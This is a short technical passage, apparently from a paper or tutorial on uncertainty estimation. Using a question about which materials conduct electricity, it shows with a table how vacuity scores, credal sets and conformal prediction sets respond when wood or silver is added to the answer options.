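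### One question with four and five options

The table applies a fixed prior weight, the credal rule and conformal prediction to the conduction question, and includes the usual vacuity for comparison. The vacuities use the earlier logits, where wood has −3, silver has 4, and adding silver lowers copper's logit from 3 to 1. The credal sets use the three adapters from the earlier example. The conformal sets use the average of the adapters' probabilities and include every option with an average of at least 0.05, for both list lengths.

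| Score | Iron, copper, rubber, glass | Wood added | Silver added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity, prior weight K | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Vacuity, prior weight 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Credal set | copper | copper | copper, silver |
| Conformal set | copper, iron | copper, iron | copper, silver |

Adding wood to the options noticeably changes only the usual vacuity. Adding silver increases the total evidence, which lowers both vacuities even though the adapters now disagree about the answer. Because of that disagreement, the credal rule returns two options instead of one. The conformal set has two options both before and after silver is added, so its size does not show the change.
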